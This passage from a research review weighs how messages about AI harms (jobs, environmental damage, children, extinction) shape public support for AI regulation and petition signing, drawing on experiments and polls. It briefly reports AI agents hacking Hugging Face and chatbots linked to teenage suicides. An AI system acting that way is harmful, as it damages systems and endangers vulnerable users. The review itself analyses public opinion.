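The pessimistic statement did not make people think they were more likely to lose their own jobs, so the researchers conclude that concern for society explains its effect on the demand for intervention better than self-interest does. A comparison by age supports this conclusion. The statement increased willingness to sign a petition by 6.7 points among participants over 65, but had no significant effect among those under 35, who have far more of their working lives ahead of them. This was one of many subgroup comparisons, so the result could easily be a coincidence.

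Across the whole sample, the pessimistic statement did not significantly change willingness to sign a petition. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, demand for intervention no longer differed by which statement they had read. An American presidential election and the fall of the German government had taken place in between, and the three paragraphs participants had read once were a very small part of what they heard about politics in that time.

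Other experiments on automation in general suggest that restrictions gain public support more easily than compensation. Haslberger and colleagues describe a 2022 study in Spain by Aina Gallego and others, in which information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. This matches what Anelli and colleagues found with their videos, although the information in the Spanish study wasn't about participants' own tasks.

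Arntz and Blesse gave some of their respondents in the United States and Germany a reassuring summary of research on automation and jobs. The summary reduced concern, but its effect on the policies people wanted depended on their prior beliefs, and some groups moved in opposite directions. An average effect close to zero can therefore occur even when people change their minds, which is a reason for some caution about the null results from Menon and Zhang.

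### Working for an algorithm and working with one

Two experiments gave people direct experience with AI, since reading a message about it is a poor substitute. In February 2023, one research team hired American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. The researchers told them that either an algorithm or a member of staff had judged whether they were suitable for a $3 task or only a $1 task. In fact, the researchers had decided this at random, and the task was the same for everyone.

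Workers read eight expert comments and rated their tone. Some read about AI's benefits, some about its risks, such as racial discrimination, and others about fashion. Four to seven days later, what appeared to be a different employer asked them whether algorithms should replace human officials in decisions such as granting parole or allocating food stamps. In all, 1,502 workers completed this survey.

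Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to workers' views on government use of algorithms, even among those it had turned down for the better-paid task. But workers under the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, and one complained that an algorithm didn't know them personally.

The comments about AI did change opinions. Compared with workers who had read about fashion, those who had read about AI's benefits were 12 points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who had read about its risks were 8 points less likely. Opinions on parole hardly changed. The effects lasted for days, and the positive comments persuaded even people who were sceptical at first.

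Messages about society did better than personal experience in this experiment, but the comparison was uneven. Missing out on two dollars is a small loss, and a hiring decision has little to do with food stamps. The comments dealt with accuracy and fairness, which matter directly for the decisions in the survey. The experiment also measured support for the government's own use of AI, so it doesn't show how either treatment would affect support for regulating AI companies.

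In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues had 1,041 working-age British adults complete three tasks, such as improving a badly written email about a dispute at work. They encouraged about half, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. They expected that seeing what ChatGPT could do would make people more afraid of losing their jobs, more negative about AI and more supportive of social policy.

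The first two predictions failed. In the control group, 19% thought that technology was likely to replace them in their job within five years. The share was 2.7 points lower among ChatGPT users, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using ChatGPT made people less keen on regulation. In the control group, 67% agreed that the government should limit some forms of AI, and 49% considered AI a serious threat to humanity. Among users, these shares were 8.3 and 10.2 points lower.

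Support for social policy nevertheless increased. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT users were 0.21 points more in favour of the government ensuring training opportunities for everyone who wants them. Support for guaranteed jobs and for unemployment benefits rose by 0.14 and 0.13 points, but neither increase was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The evidence for a general shift towards progressive policy is therefore weak. The published version, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), claims more narrowly that using AI strengthens support for "activating social policy", meaning help to find or prepare for work.

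The researchers think ChatGPT users expected to benefit from AI themselves but became concerned about other workers. They had not preregistered this explanation, and they asked participants only about the risk to their own jobs, so it is unknown whether concern for others rose. The tasks might also have contributed to the result. In one, participants judged two essays, one for and one against a universal basic income. The control group had to read the essays unaided, while ChatGPT users could have relied on the system's account of them, which might have influenced their views on social policy.

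People without a university degree reacted more as the original theory predicted. The share who feared losing their job to someone with better technological skills rose from 6% to 14% when they used ChatGPT, and their support for guaranteed jobs rose more than graduates' did. Only 213 participants had no degree, so this result is little more than a lead for further research, but it suggests that feeling personally at risk could still increase demand for help.

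Everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account at a time when most British adults had never used it, so they were probably more comfortable with the technology than their colleagues. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* acknowledges that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely. Later survey evidence from the United States fits this, as workers who use generative AI for more hours a week are more afraid of it, even within the same group of occupations.

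### Electricity, scams and private data

AI's use of electricity could cost people money, because data centres might raise their bills. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI and energy on 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could help reduce energy use and emissions from buildings. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity a year as Ireland, and that this would make it harder to limit climate change. A control group read neither message.

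The negative message increased support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100, where the control group averaged 42. The positive message reduced support by 4.2 points, but this change was not statistically significant. Because the researchers had predicted the direction of each effect, they used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The P-value for the negative message was 0.027. A two-sided test would double it to 0.054, so the evidence for the effect is reasonable but not strong.

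The same message lowered people's opinion of AI's environmental impact by 29 points. Opinions about AI changed more than five times as much as support for regulating it. Similarly, in the news article experiment, a negative article made people far more pessimistic about daily life but only slightly more supportive of federal regulation.

The harm described in this experiment was shared and fairly abstract rather than personal in the ordinary sense. The text compared AI with whole countries and never mentioned the reader's electricity bill, water supply or neighbourhood. Participants apparently understood it that way, since the negative message lowered their expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points and of its effect on their own lives by 5.7 points. The second result was not robust when the researchers left out control variables. If anything, the study shows that a message about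 this kind of harm can win some support for a rule aimed directly at that harm.

A personal version would warn that a nearby data centre could add a specific amount to the reader's monthly electricity bill. That might be more persuasive, since most opponents of local data centres already give electricity costs as a reason. But it might lead people to demand cheaper electricity or a different site for the data centre, without changing how they want the government to regulate AI.

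None of these experiments warned people that they could lose money to an AI scam or have their private data exposed and then asked about regulation. The experiment on stories with a single victim included deepfakes but measured only concern, so it doesn't show whether frightened readers would support a law or only take their own precautions, such as hanging up on unknown callers.

Threats of scams and privacy loss may affect support for regulation differently than the threat of job loss does. Most Americans already think AI puts their own personal information at risk, so a warning about privacy wouldn't have to convince them that they could be harmed themselves. The proposed rule can also closely match the threat, as a ban on selling voice recordings would match the threat of voice cloning. But people can change a password or agree on a family code word in minutes, which is much easier than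 retraining for a new career. If private action replaces political action, a campaign would be most likely to see this happen with scams and privacy.

### Does personal relevance change policy views?

Effects on support for regulation often differ from effects on support for other economic policies within the same experiment. The table lists the treatments roughly from most to least personal.

| Experiment | What people learned or did | Regulation or limits on AI | Redistribution or training |
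|---|---|---|---|
| Dollman | People with their profile would gain or lose from AI | Not measured | No detectable effect on economic ideology |
| Anelli and colleagues | Watched AI perform their occupation's core task | Affected support | No effect on redistribution |
| Golin and Rauh | Chance of job loss in their occupation | No result reported | Changed preferred taxes and handouts |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Used ChatGPT for work tasks | Support for limits fell 8.3 points | Support for training rose 0.21 on a five-point scale |
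| Menon and Zhang | AI would replace workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060 | No effect on limits to automation | No effect on basic income or retraining |
| Battiston and colleagues | AI would destroy jobs across the economy | About 2 points more support, as after the optimistic statement | About 2 points more support, as after the optimistic statement |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI uses as much electricity as a country | Support rose 5.4 on a 200-point scale | Not measured |

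The effects don't shrink steadily from the top of the table to the bottom, as they would if personal relevance were what mattered. The methods differ too much for a firm ranking, but "personal" also covers three claims that might persuade people for different reasons.

No experiment in the table really told participants "this will happen to you", because researchers can't know any individual's future. Even Dollman's fake algorithm predicted only what would happen to people with a similar profile. A survey of British workers gives some indirect evidence. The 24% who expected to lose from AI and the 10% who expected to gain supported redistribution to a similar degree, but they differed over immigration and over investment in education and training. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as their level of education, which could hide an effect of the expectation itself.

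The claim that AI is already replacing people is about both timing and proof. Menon and Zhang did not test it, because their earliest date was still two years away. The occupational videos did show something in the present, and they affected support for regulation. The American survey of AI users also suggests that workers judge the threat more by what they have seen AI do than by layoffs in the labour market. A demonstration may therefore help a campaign more than a forecast of imminent job losses. But a demonstration can also backfire, as it did in the British experiment. People who watched ChatGPT help them with an email wanted fewer limits on AI, presumably because they saw a useful tool, whereas the occupational videos showed a possible replacement.

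Most of the supposedly personal experiments tested the third claim, "this is happening to people like you". Golin and Rauh's figures and the occupational videos both concerned a whole occupation. A nurse who learns that AI threatens nursing may fear for her own income, or she may feel loyal to her colleagues and think that patients deserve a human nurse. Either reaction would make her more likely to support a limit on AI, and a campaign would have difficulty telling which one she had.

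Retired workers could help separate self-interest from other motives. A retired nurse has no job to lose, so if a message about nursing moves her as much as it moves a working nurse, self-interest can't be the main reason. Comparing nurses who read about nursing with nurses who read about accountancy would show whether the occupation matters. The same study should include separate questions about regulation, redistribution and private plans, since a single question about "policy" wouldn't measure the differences between them.

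Two registered trials include some of these measures. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, planned to assign people to one of six information treatments or a control group and study support for national and global AI governance. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), which ran in June 2026, has separate indexes for AI regulation and redistribution and records whether participants choose to improve their skills.

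## Tests of which messages make people act

The experiments on jobs, money and privacy mostly measured opinions. Since October 2025, several groups have also tested which warnings would make someone sign a petition or write to a representative. Two of these tests rank AI threats. Extinction comes last in both, but jobs come first in one and environmental harm comes first in the other.

### How MaxDiff ranks messages

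Three organisations ran the American test: the Seismic Foundation; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online, weighting the answers by gender, age, region, education and presidential vote in 2024. Trippenbach and colleagues, from these organisations, tested 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They kept the messages similar in length so that longer ones would have no advantage.

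The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They used MaxDiff, which makes people choose between messages they might otherwise rate equally. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from the 18, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Counting repeats, each person saw 60 messages and the whole sample saw 63,780, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

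A simple way to score a message is to take the percentage of its appearances in which people picked it as most compelling, then subtract the percentage in which they picked it as least compelling. The table uses invented figures for a test with four messages.

| Invented message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could take your job | 40% | 15% | +25 |
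| AI is making the rich richer | 37% | 37% | 0 |
| AI could help terrorists build a weapon | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| AI could wipe out humanity | 15% | 40% | −25 |

Every set has one winner and one loser, so the scores always average zero and could stay the same even if all four messages became twice as persuasive. A message can also score zero either because it divides people, like the one about the rich in the table, or because it leaves most of them indifferent, like the one about terrorists.

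Something similar happened with the real messages about mental health. One of them, in the voice of a person whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, scored so low that it pulled down the theme's average. Without it, the theme scored about zero, because respondents picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst.

### Jobs first, extinction last

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, so a campaign on that theme may depend less on exact wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest.

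The ranking of messages varied between groups. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality, and the weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. In the detailed results, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that existential risk was the lowest-performing theme across all demographics.

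Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain a large gap between jobs and extinction. The wording is a bigger concern. Only three sentences represented each theme, and the therapist message shows how much one sentence can hurt a theme's result. Extinction is also harder to explain in a short message than losing a job. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that the theme mattered more than its presentation, but acknowledged that they tested few of the many possible messages.

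The job message won, but participants in the researchers' own focus groups tended to think of retraining rather than political action. Respondents who pick the job message as most compelling may be showing what worries them most, even if they would never write to Congress about it. Messages about children might mobilize people better. Focus-group participants repeatedly brought up Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. Parents can't address that danger by retraining, and the company that made the chatbot is an obvious target for regulation.

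### Why a ranking can't measure persuasion

The paper presents the test as experimental validation, but the test had no control group. Suppose that 80% of people who have read no message support mandatory safety testing. The job message might raise support to 90% and the extinction message to 85%, or the job message might leave support at 80% and the extinction message might reduce it to 75%. People could rank the job message first in either case, but the messages would help a campaigner only in the first.

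A ranking could even put a less persuasive message first. People may find a warning compelling because they already agree with it, in which case it can change few minds. The Quinnipiac polls found that most Americans already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. An extinction message might seem less compelling but change more minds, since fewer people believe it at the start.

People also misjudge what would motivate them. *Tell, don't ask* (Shreedhar, 2026) describes a social media campaign designed with the climate group Extinction Rebellion to test which messages get attention. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people said beforehand that gentle, polite messages would motivate them. When the team tested the messages on 350,000 Facebook users, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better, as did images of floods close to home.

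This experiment compared tones of voice more than threats, and engaging with an advertisement is a very small step towards political action, so the result doesn't show that the American ranking is wrong. It does show that what people say will motivate them can be the opposite of what actually does, and MaxDiff relies entirely on what people say.

### A British trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered randomized trial with 3,467 British adults in 2026. The trial tested 11 arguments about AI, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. The organisation reports in *The data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026) that environmental damage was the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job loss, the harm people mention most often without prompting,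 ranked much lower, and extinction came last.

The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives scores from the trial's index of willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Neither account explains how the researchers built the index. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that they set the leading harm at 100 and scaled the others to match. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act.

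The underlying differences could be small. Suppose, as an invented example, that people who read nothing average 4.00 on a seven-point scale of willingness to act, while those who read about the environment average 4.50, jobs 4.29 and extinction 4.07. If the largest gain over the group that read nothing is set to 100, the three messages score 100, 58 and 14, although the environment and extinction averages differ by less than half a point.

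The trial's main advantage over the American test is that it recorded an action. According to the forum post, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Neither account breaks this total down by the argument participants read, so they don't show whether people who read about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction. They also don't show how many people would have signed without reading anything.

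Such differences would also have been hard to detect. If each participant read about one harm and the 11 groups were the same size, each group had about 315 people. With a quarter of people signing, two groups would need to differ by about seven percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, before any correction for comparing many groups. The index may therefore rank arguments more finely than signature rates can.

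It is also unclear whether "strongest predictor" refers to an effect of the argument or only a correlation. If people randomly assigned to read about the environment became more willing to act than the other groups, the argument caused the difference. But if people who were already concerned about the environment were more willing to act, talking about it to everyone else might achieve nothing.

The finding about anger is also a correlation. Social Change Lab describes anger as the emotion "most strongly associated" with action, ahead of fear and anxiety, while the forum post calls it the only emotion that predicted action. People who already distrust technology companies might be quicker both to get angry at a message about AI and to sign a petition, whatever the message says. To show that anger causes action, a study would have to randomly assign people to versions of the same argument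 that provoke different amounts of anger. Even if anger does cause action, it may not increase policy support. In the largest climate experiment, upsetting messages increased sharing on social media but reduced policy support among doubters.

Social Change Lab listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, an earlier proposal on Manifund, a website that raises money for charitable projects. The fund has directed more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, and the article in Waging Nonviolence calls on other funders to do the same. This funding is relevant because a finding that environmental harm mobilizes people best helps that appeal. Preregistration can't control which results go into a short article or how the article words them.

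### Jobs or the environment?

The two rankings disagree less than they seem to. Environmental harm could not have ranked first in the American test, because that test had no environmental theme.

| Threat | Trippenbach and colleagues, United States, October 2025 | Social Change Lab, Britain, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | Not tested | 100, first of 11 |
| Jobs | First of six themes | 58 |
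| Children | Second of six themes | Not a separate argument |
| Relationships | Not tested | 38 |
| Extinction | Last of six themes | 14, last of 11 |

Messages about jobs did much better than messages about extinction in both tests. Because the tests used different methods in different countries, their agreement is the best evidence here that extinction is a weak opening message for the general public. The strong result for children still has to be checked with a test like the British one. The low score for relationships may not apply to messages about children, since a message about a lonely adult's chatbot is very different from one about a teenager's.

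Americans might also have ranked environmental harm highly if it had been an option. Waging Nonviolence cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant. The most common reasons for opposing a data centre were environmental, including water, energy, noise and pollution.

The studies' methods could also explain part of the difference. Asking people to pick the most compelling of four sentences favours threats they recognise at once, such as losing a job. The British participants spent time reading about a harm and then considered what they would do about it. A worker might then wonder what a petition could do for her job, a doubt that also appeared in the American focus groups. A proposed data centre, by contrast, needs planning permission, zoning approval and a water permit, and officials can refuse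 any of them.

Environmental messages may also reach people who are used to campaigning. The "World Guardians" in the five-country survey worry more about climate change than the average respondent and often sign petitions. If Britain has many such people, a message about water and energy could get a good response there because it offers experienced petitioners a familiar cause, though it might do less for people who have never signed a petition.

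Social Change Lab's funding proposal included matching experiments in the United States and Britain. Results from an American version would show how much of the difference comes from nationality. A fuller answer would require testing the same messages and petition in both countries, with a control group in each, and reporting signing rates for each message.

### Starting with present problems

Both rankings compare the threats with each other, but a campaign can combine several in one speech. Engagious, a message-testing firm, tried this with American focus groups in July and August 2026. Its script began with AI's current problems, went on to future risks and then argued for regulation. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part.

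In the second round, Engagious added a real example of harm, that summer's hack of Hugging Face by AI agents, to make the catastrophic risks plausible. Its *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that this "made a real difference", though the firm hadn't expected to need such an example. After hearing about both present problems and future risks, conservative participants were "grudgingly willing" to accept government regulation.

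The new script also led participants to mention *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious suggests this may be because the script acknowledged that AI risk sounded like science fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that such films make the danger seem unreal, but participants who thought of them still found the danger more plausible. A speaker may therefore do better to admit the resemblance than to leave it unmentioned.

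The firm changed the script in at least two ways between rounds, so it's unclear whether the incident, the admission or both made the difference. Focus groups are useful for learning how people talk about a subject, but they are small and participants influence one another, so they can't show how many voters a script would persuade. The result fits the strong response to the story about an AI-designed nerve agent, which also made a future danger easier to picture by describing a particular event.

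No one has tested the order of the script. It seems sensible to begin with what people already believe, but the incident might work just as well on its own. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to hear the same passages in different orders, or with one passage missing.

Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* suggests that the best message depends on the listener. With philanthropic funding, Diffusion surveyed 2,911 British adults, held five focus groups, and sorted the public into six mindsets. It reports that these mindsets predict how people respond to messages more reliably than any single demographic characteristic. If that is right, an average such as Social Change Lab's 58 for jobs could combine people who find the argument powerful with people who are indifferent to it, and a campaign that chose its audience by age or sex would miss the difference.

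However, the mindsets presumably reflect people's existing views about AI, so it isn't surprising that they predict reactions to AI messages better than age does. A tougher test would be whether the six mindsets predict reactions better than a single question about how worried someone is. Even an accurate prediction of who will like a message doesn't show whether the message changed their opinion or led them to act.

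### When opinions and actions come apart

A campaign may not be able to find the messages that produce the most action by measuring which ones change opinions most. In two large preregistered experiments in 2026, conversational AI models tried to persuade 14,779 people, in some cases to change an opinion and in others to sign a real petition or donate to charity. The conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but there was no evidence of a correlation between how well the AI changed attitudes and how well it changed behaviour.

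The increase in signing is striking because Amsalem and Zoizner's review of framing experiments found negligible effects on behaviour. A conversation allows a direct request for a signature and a reply to each objection, whereas a framed message doesn't allow replies. A campaign may therefore gain more signatures by improving how it asks for them than by changing which threat it mentions. These experiments didn't compare personal and civilizational warnings about AI, so they don't show which kind a campaigner should use.

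Finding no correlation also doesn't prove that attitudes are irrelevant. People who oppose AI regulation are unlikely to sign a petition for it. But many people already support it, and whether they sign may depend on whether they have a spare minute, trust the organiser or believe that a signature will help. A message could strengthen their support without affecting any of these.

*Monthly contestation updates* (2026), from the Contentious Politics of AI Network, describes research by Social Change Lab in which AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern of any AI risk. The network, which follows protests against AI, infers that warfare is the issue most likely to start a protest movement. But in Social Change Lab's own account, environmental harm ranked first for willingness to act. If both summaries describe the same trial, the network mistakenly assumed that the risk people worried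 about most was also the one they were most willing to act on, as any campaigner reading an opinion poll could.

Real campaigns provide some evidence, though it is hard to interpret. The forum post contrasts a February 2026 protest in London by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, with a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people came to the protest, PauseAI's largest so far, and more than 1,800 signed the petition, which ended the project. Seattle residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails before it paused data centre construction, according to Waging Nonviolence.

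This comparison is unfair to PauseAI, although the post treats it as confirming Social Change Lab's results. Joining a march takes most of a day, while signing a petition takes a minute. The people in Pennsylvania also had a specific decision to influence, and they could expect the result to affect them. A better comparison would use a petition about extinction risk that supported a particular bill shortly before a vote. It might still attract fewer people, but the difference would better reflect how people respond to the threat, because the requests would be more alike.

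None of the message tests included legislators, whose support also matters. The same post credits ControlAI, another campaign group, with using warnings of catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to support AI safety measures publicly. A warning that fails as a slogan might still persuade a legislator in a private meeting where someone has an hour to explain it.

### Andrew Ng's objection

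The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng objects that campaigners look for whatever message alarms people. A group might start with extinction, switch to jobs when extinction tests badly, then move on to data centres when another test shows that environmental messages work better. It would be changing its message because it had learned more about its audience, without any new evidence about AI.

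Some of the advice that comes with these tests supports his complaint. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that vivid cases can mislead people about how common a harm is, but recommend stories of present-day harm "regardless of how common they may be". They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to work on AI, but advise giving the public other reasons. The forum post is blunter about opponents of data centres: "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." A resident who joined a campaign to protect her water supply might feel used if she learned that the organisers mainly cared about superintelligence.

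The reply is that the harms are real, and a true statement about a teenager's death or an electricity bill is still true after being tested on a panel. Any explanation also involves choosing where to begin. The forum post, as its title suggests, is about the first sentence, and its author wants people to hear about the larger risks later. Engagious' script covered present problems and future dangers together, so listeners could judge both before forming a view on regulation.

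This reply works only if the campaigners believe each claim and make clear how common the harm is. The proposed rule should also address the harm the message describes. For example, a campaign can honestly use a chatbot's effect on children to argue for safety tests that cover conversations with children, but it would mislead an accountant if it promised that the same tests will save her job.

Campaigners also have a practical reason to take the objection seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign about everyday harms could provoke the industry into dismissing AI risk as a moral panic. An organisation that has talked openly about both everyday and civilizational risks from the start can answer that charge more easily than one whose private documents show a different concern from its public one.

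## Which rules and which voters each kind of argument attracts

Warnings about jobs, scams, extinction and electricity bills may bring different people into the same campaign, but they won't necessarily want the same rules. American polls find wide agreement that the makers of advanced AI should have to meet safety requirements. Voters agree less about pauses and data centres, and politicians who worry about jobs often disagree about how to help workers.

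### From worries to rules

The table lists four common worries, the rules that address each most directly, and other rules that could also help. The matches are based on what each rule would do, not on polling.

| Worry | Most direct rules | Other rules that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Losing work | Retraining, unemployment benefits, redistribution, limits on automation | A pause, which would delay systems that could replace more workers |
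| Scams and loss of privacy | Consumer protection and data law | Safety testing, if it covers fraud and leaks of personal data |
| Catastrophe | Safety testing, shutdown requirements, pauses | Limits on data centres large enough to train the most advanced systems |
| Bills, noise and water use near data centres | Limits on data centres, rules about who pays for their electricity | A pause, which would reduce demand for new ones |

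A pause would help with at least three of these worries, so people could support it for different reasons. But some of the rules conflict. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,000 adults, who could choose several policies. The most popular was a tax on AI companies and data centres that would pay a dividend to all Americans (40%), followed by free retraining (37%), while 18% wanted to ban the use of AI. The dividend would presumably grow with the industry, so a worker who wants it has a reason to oppose a long pause.

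People who share a worry may still disagree about the remedy. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and about 500 more in 2023. Almost half expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their area, while 17% expected an increase. Most (76%) thought retraining would be beneficial, but only 24% thought the same of a universal basic income. Stricter data privacy rules were the most popular policy, at 80%.

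Democratic and Republican officials mostly expected similar effects from AI, but Democrats were more supportive of retraining, wage subsidies, stronger safety nets and safety regulation. A warning about jobs could therefore persuade both parties that there is a problem without getting them to agree on a solution. But these opinions can change quickly. The share of Republican officials who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% between the two surveys, taken before and after the release of ChatGPT.

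### Support depends on the alternative

The AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, shortly before that summer's hacking incidents. In its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. The institute recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join, and gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points.

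| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
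| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Federal testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

This range doesn't measure the effect of emphasis framing, because the questions involve different rules and alternatives. The question with the highest support included the claim that standards would stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control, and no drawbacks. The one with the lowest support included critics' warnings about government influence over private companies and slower development. But objections can't explain the whole difference, since the question about mandatory safety testing included similar warnings and still had 71% support.

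The institute attributes the range to split-sample experiments, in which different people see different wordings. However, the crosstabs published by the AI Policy Institute (2026) show that nearly the whole sample answered each question they cover, so earlier questions may have influenced later answers.

The alternative offered had its clearest effect on support for a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When it was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. At least 42% of respondents must therefore have chosen the ban over no regulation but not over safety standards. A group campaigning for a pause could accurately quote the first result, and its opponents the second.

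Opinion on data centres followed the same pattern. Offered a choice between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was allowing them with guardrails, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the guardrails. The guardrails applied to the AI systems in the data centre and could include safety and security requirements, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks, and retraining or other help for workers.

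None of these guardrails would reduce electricity bills, water use or noise, the reasons opponents most often gave Quinnipiac. Many people who choose a ban may therefore be objecting to unregulated AI as much as to the data centre itself. *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (Morrone, 2026), published by Axios, describes a poll that fits this reading, in which only a small fraction of opponents lived near a data centre. The consulting firm behind that poll advises leading AI companies, which would benefit if opposition seemed to have little to do with local conditions.

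The guardrails combined protection from catastrophe with help for workers, so we can't tell from the result which of them won people over. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) describes "majority support" for a data centre with guardrails, but the only alternative in that question was an unregulated data centre. When people could choose a ban instead, 47% accepted the data centre with guardrails.

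A rule that addressed the local harms of data centers might win over more of the remaining opponents. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports a December 2025 poll in which the most appealing approach to building data centers was one that protected consumers from high costs and environmental damage.

### Do different worries lead to different rules?

None of these polls asked people which AI danger worried them most and then compared the rules they chose. The international experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* comes closer, because participants considered regulation of AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare separately. In December 2025, the researchers surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. For each area, participants read about the benefits and risks of AI and then compared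 three pairs of invented regulations.

The researchers randomly varied the features of each regulation to measure how much each feature affected people's choices. Participants chose regulations meant to protect people's safety about 56% of the time and those meant to promote innovation about 44%. This gap of 12 percentage points was about four times as large as either the preference for rules written by government over rules written by technology firms or the preference for international over national rules.

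The preference for safety was about equally strong in all three areas. People had no clear preference between government and technology firms when the rules concerned work, but they preferred government for policing and warfare. Support for international rules was strongest for warfare. Someone who worries about jobs and someone who worries about weapons may therefore agree that rules should put safety first but disagree about who should write them.

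The preference for safety was strong in Britain, Germany and the United States, but in China it was too small to be statistically significant. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, which matters for campaigns for a treaty to prevent catastrophe.

People preferred safety more strongly if they expected AI to affect them personally, or if they expected it to affect them negatively, though warning people about personal effects might not strengthen that preference. General support for regulation did not differ significantly by occupation. The researchers suggest that concern about jobs is widely shared. If so, a campaign wouldn't need a different message for each profession.

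In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to link perceived risk to support for specific restrictions. They gave each person a risk score by averaging their agreement with four statements, that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm them personally, people in the United States and future generations. They then compared this score with support for slowing AI development and for banning advanced AI, including the data centres needed to train systems smarter than humans.

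After accounting for demographic differences and trust, people whose risk score was one standard deviation higher were 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing AI development and 0.59 more supportive of bans. People who trusted government more were somewhat more supportive of both, while those who trusted AI technology more were less supportive. People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing development, but not clearly more or less supportive of bans.

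The risk score combines personal and civilizational worry, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Analyzing the four statements separately might not distinguish the two worries clearly either, because people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. It would still be worth trying, and the data are public.

A German telephone survey of 1,506 people, also from 2023, suggests that fear of losing control of AI affects how strict people want rules to be more than whether they want any. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) modelled how people's answers depended on one another. About 90% wanted legal requirements for AI, and this fear had little connection with that answer. But the model estimated that 48% of people who strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable thought the European Union's planned rules were not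 strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed.

Among Germans who saw AI as at least partly a risk, support for legal requirements depended most on what they thought of the EU's rules and how they planned to vote. It depended less on which risks they mentioned, such as job loss or loss of control. But support was so high that there was little variation to explain.

### Differences by party, age, sex and income

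The table shows the percentage of each party, sex and age group in the AI Policy Institute's survey who supported or chose each option. "AI ban" means the temporary ban on more powerful systems.

| Option | Democrats | Republicans | Women | Men | Age 18–34 | Age 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch | 88 | 83 | 85 | 87 | 74 | 94 |
| Mandatory safety testing | 72 | 72 | 70 | 73 | 46 | 83 |
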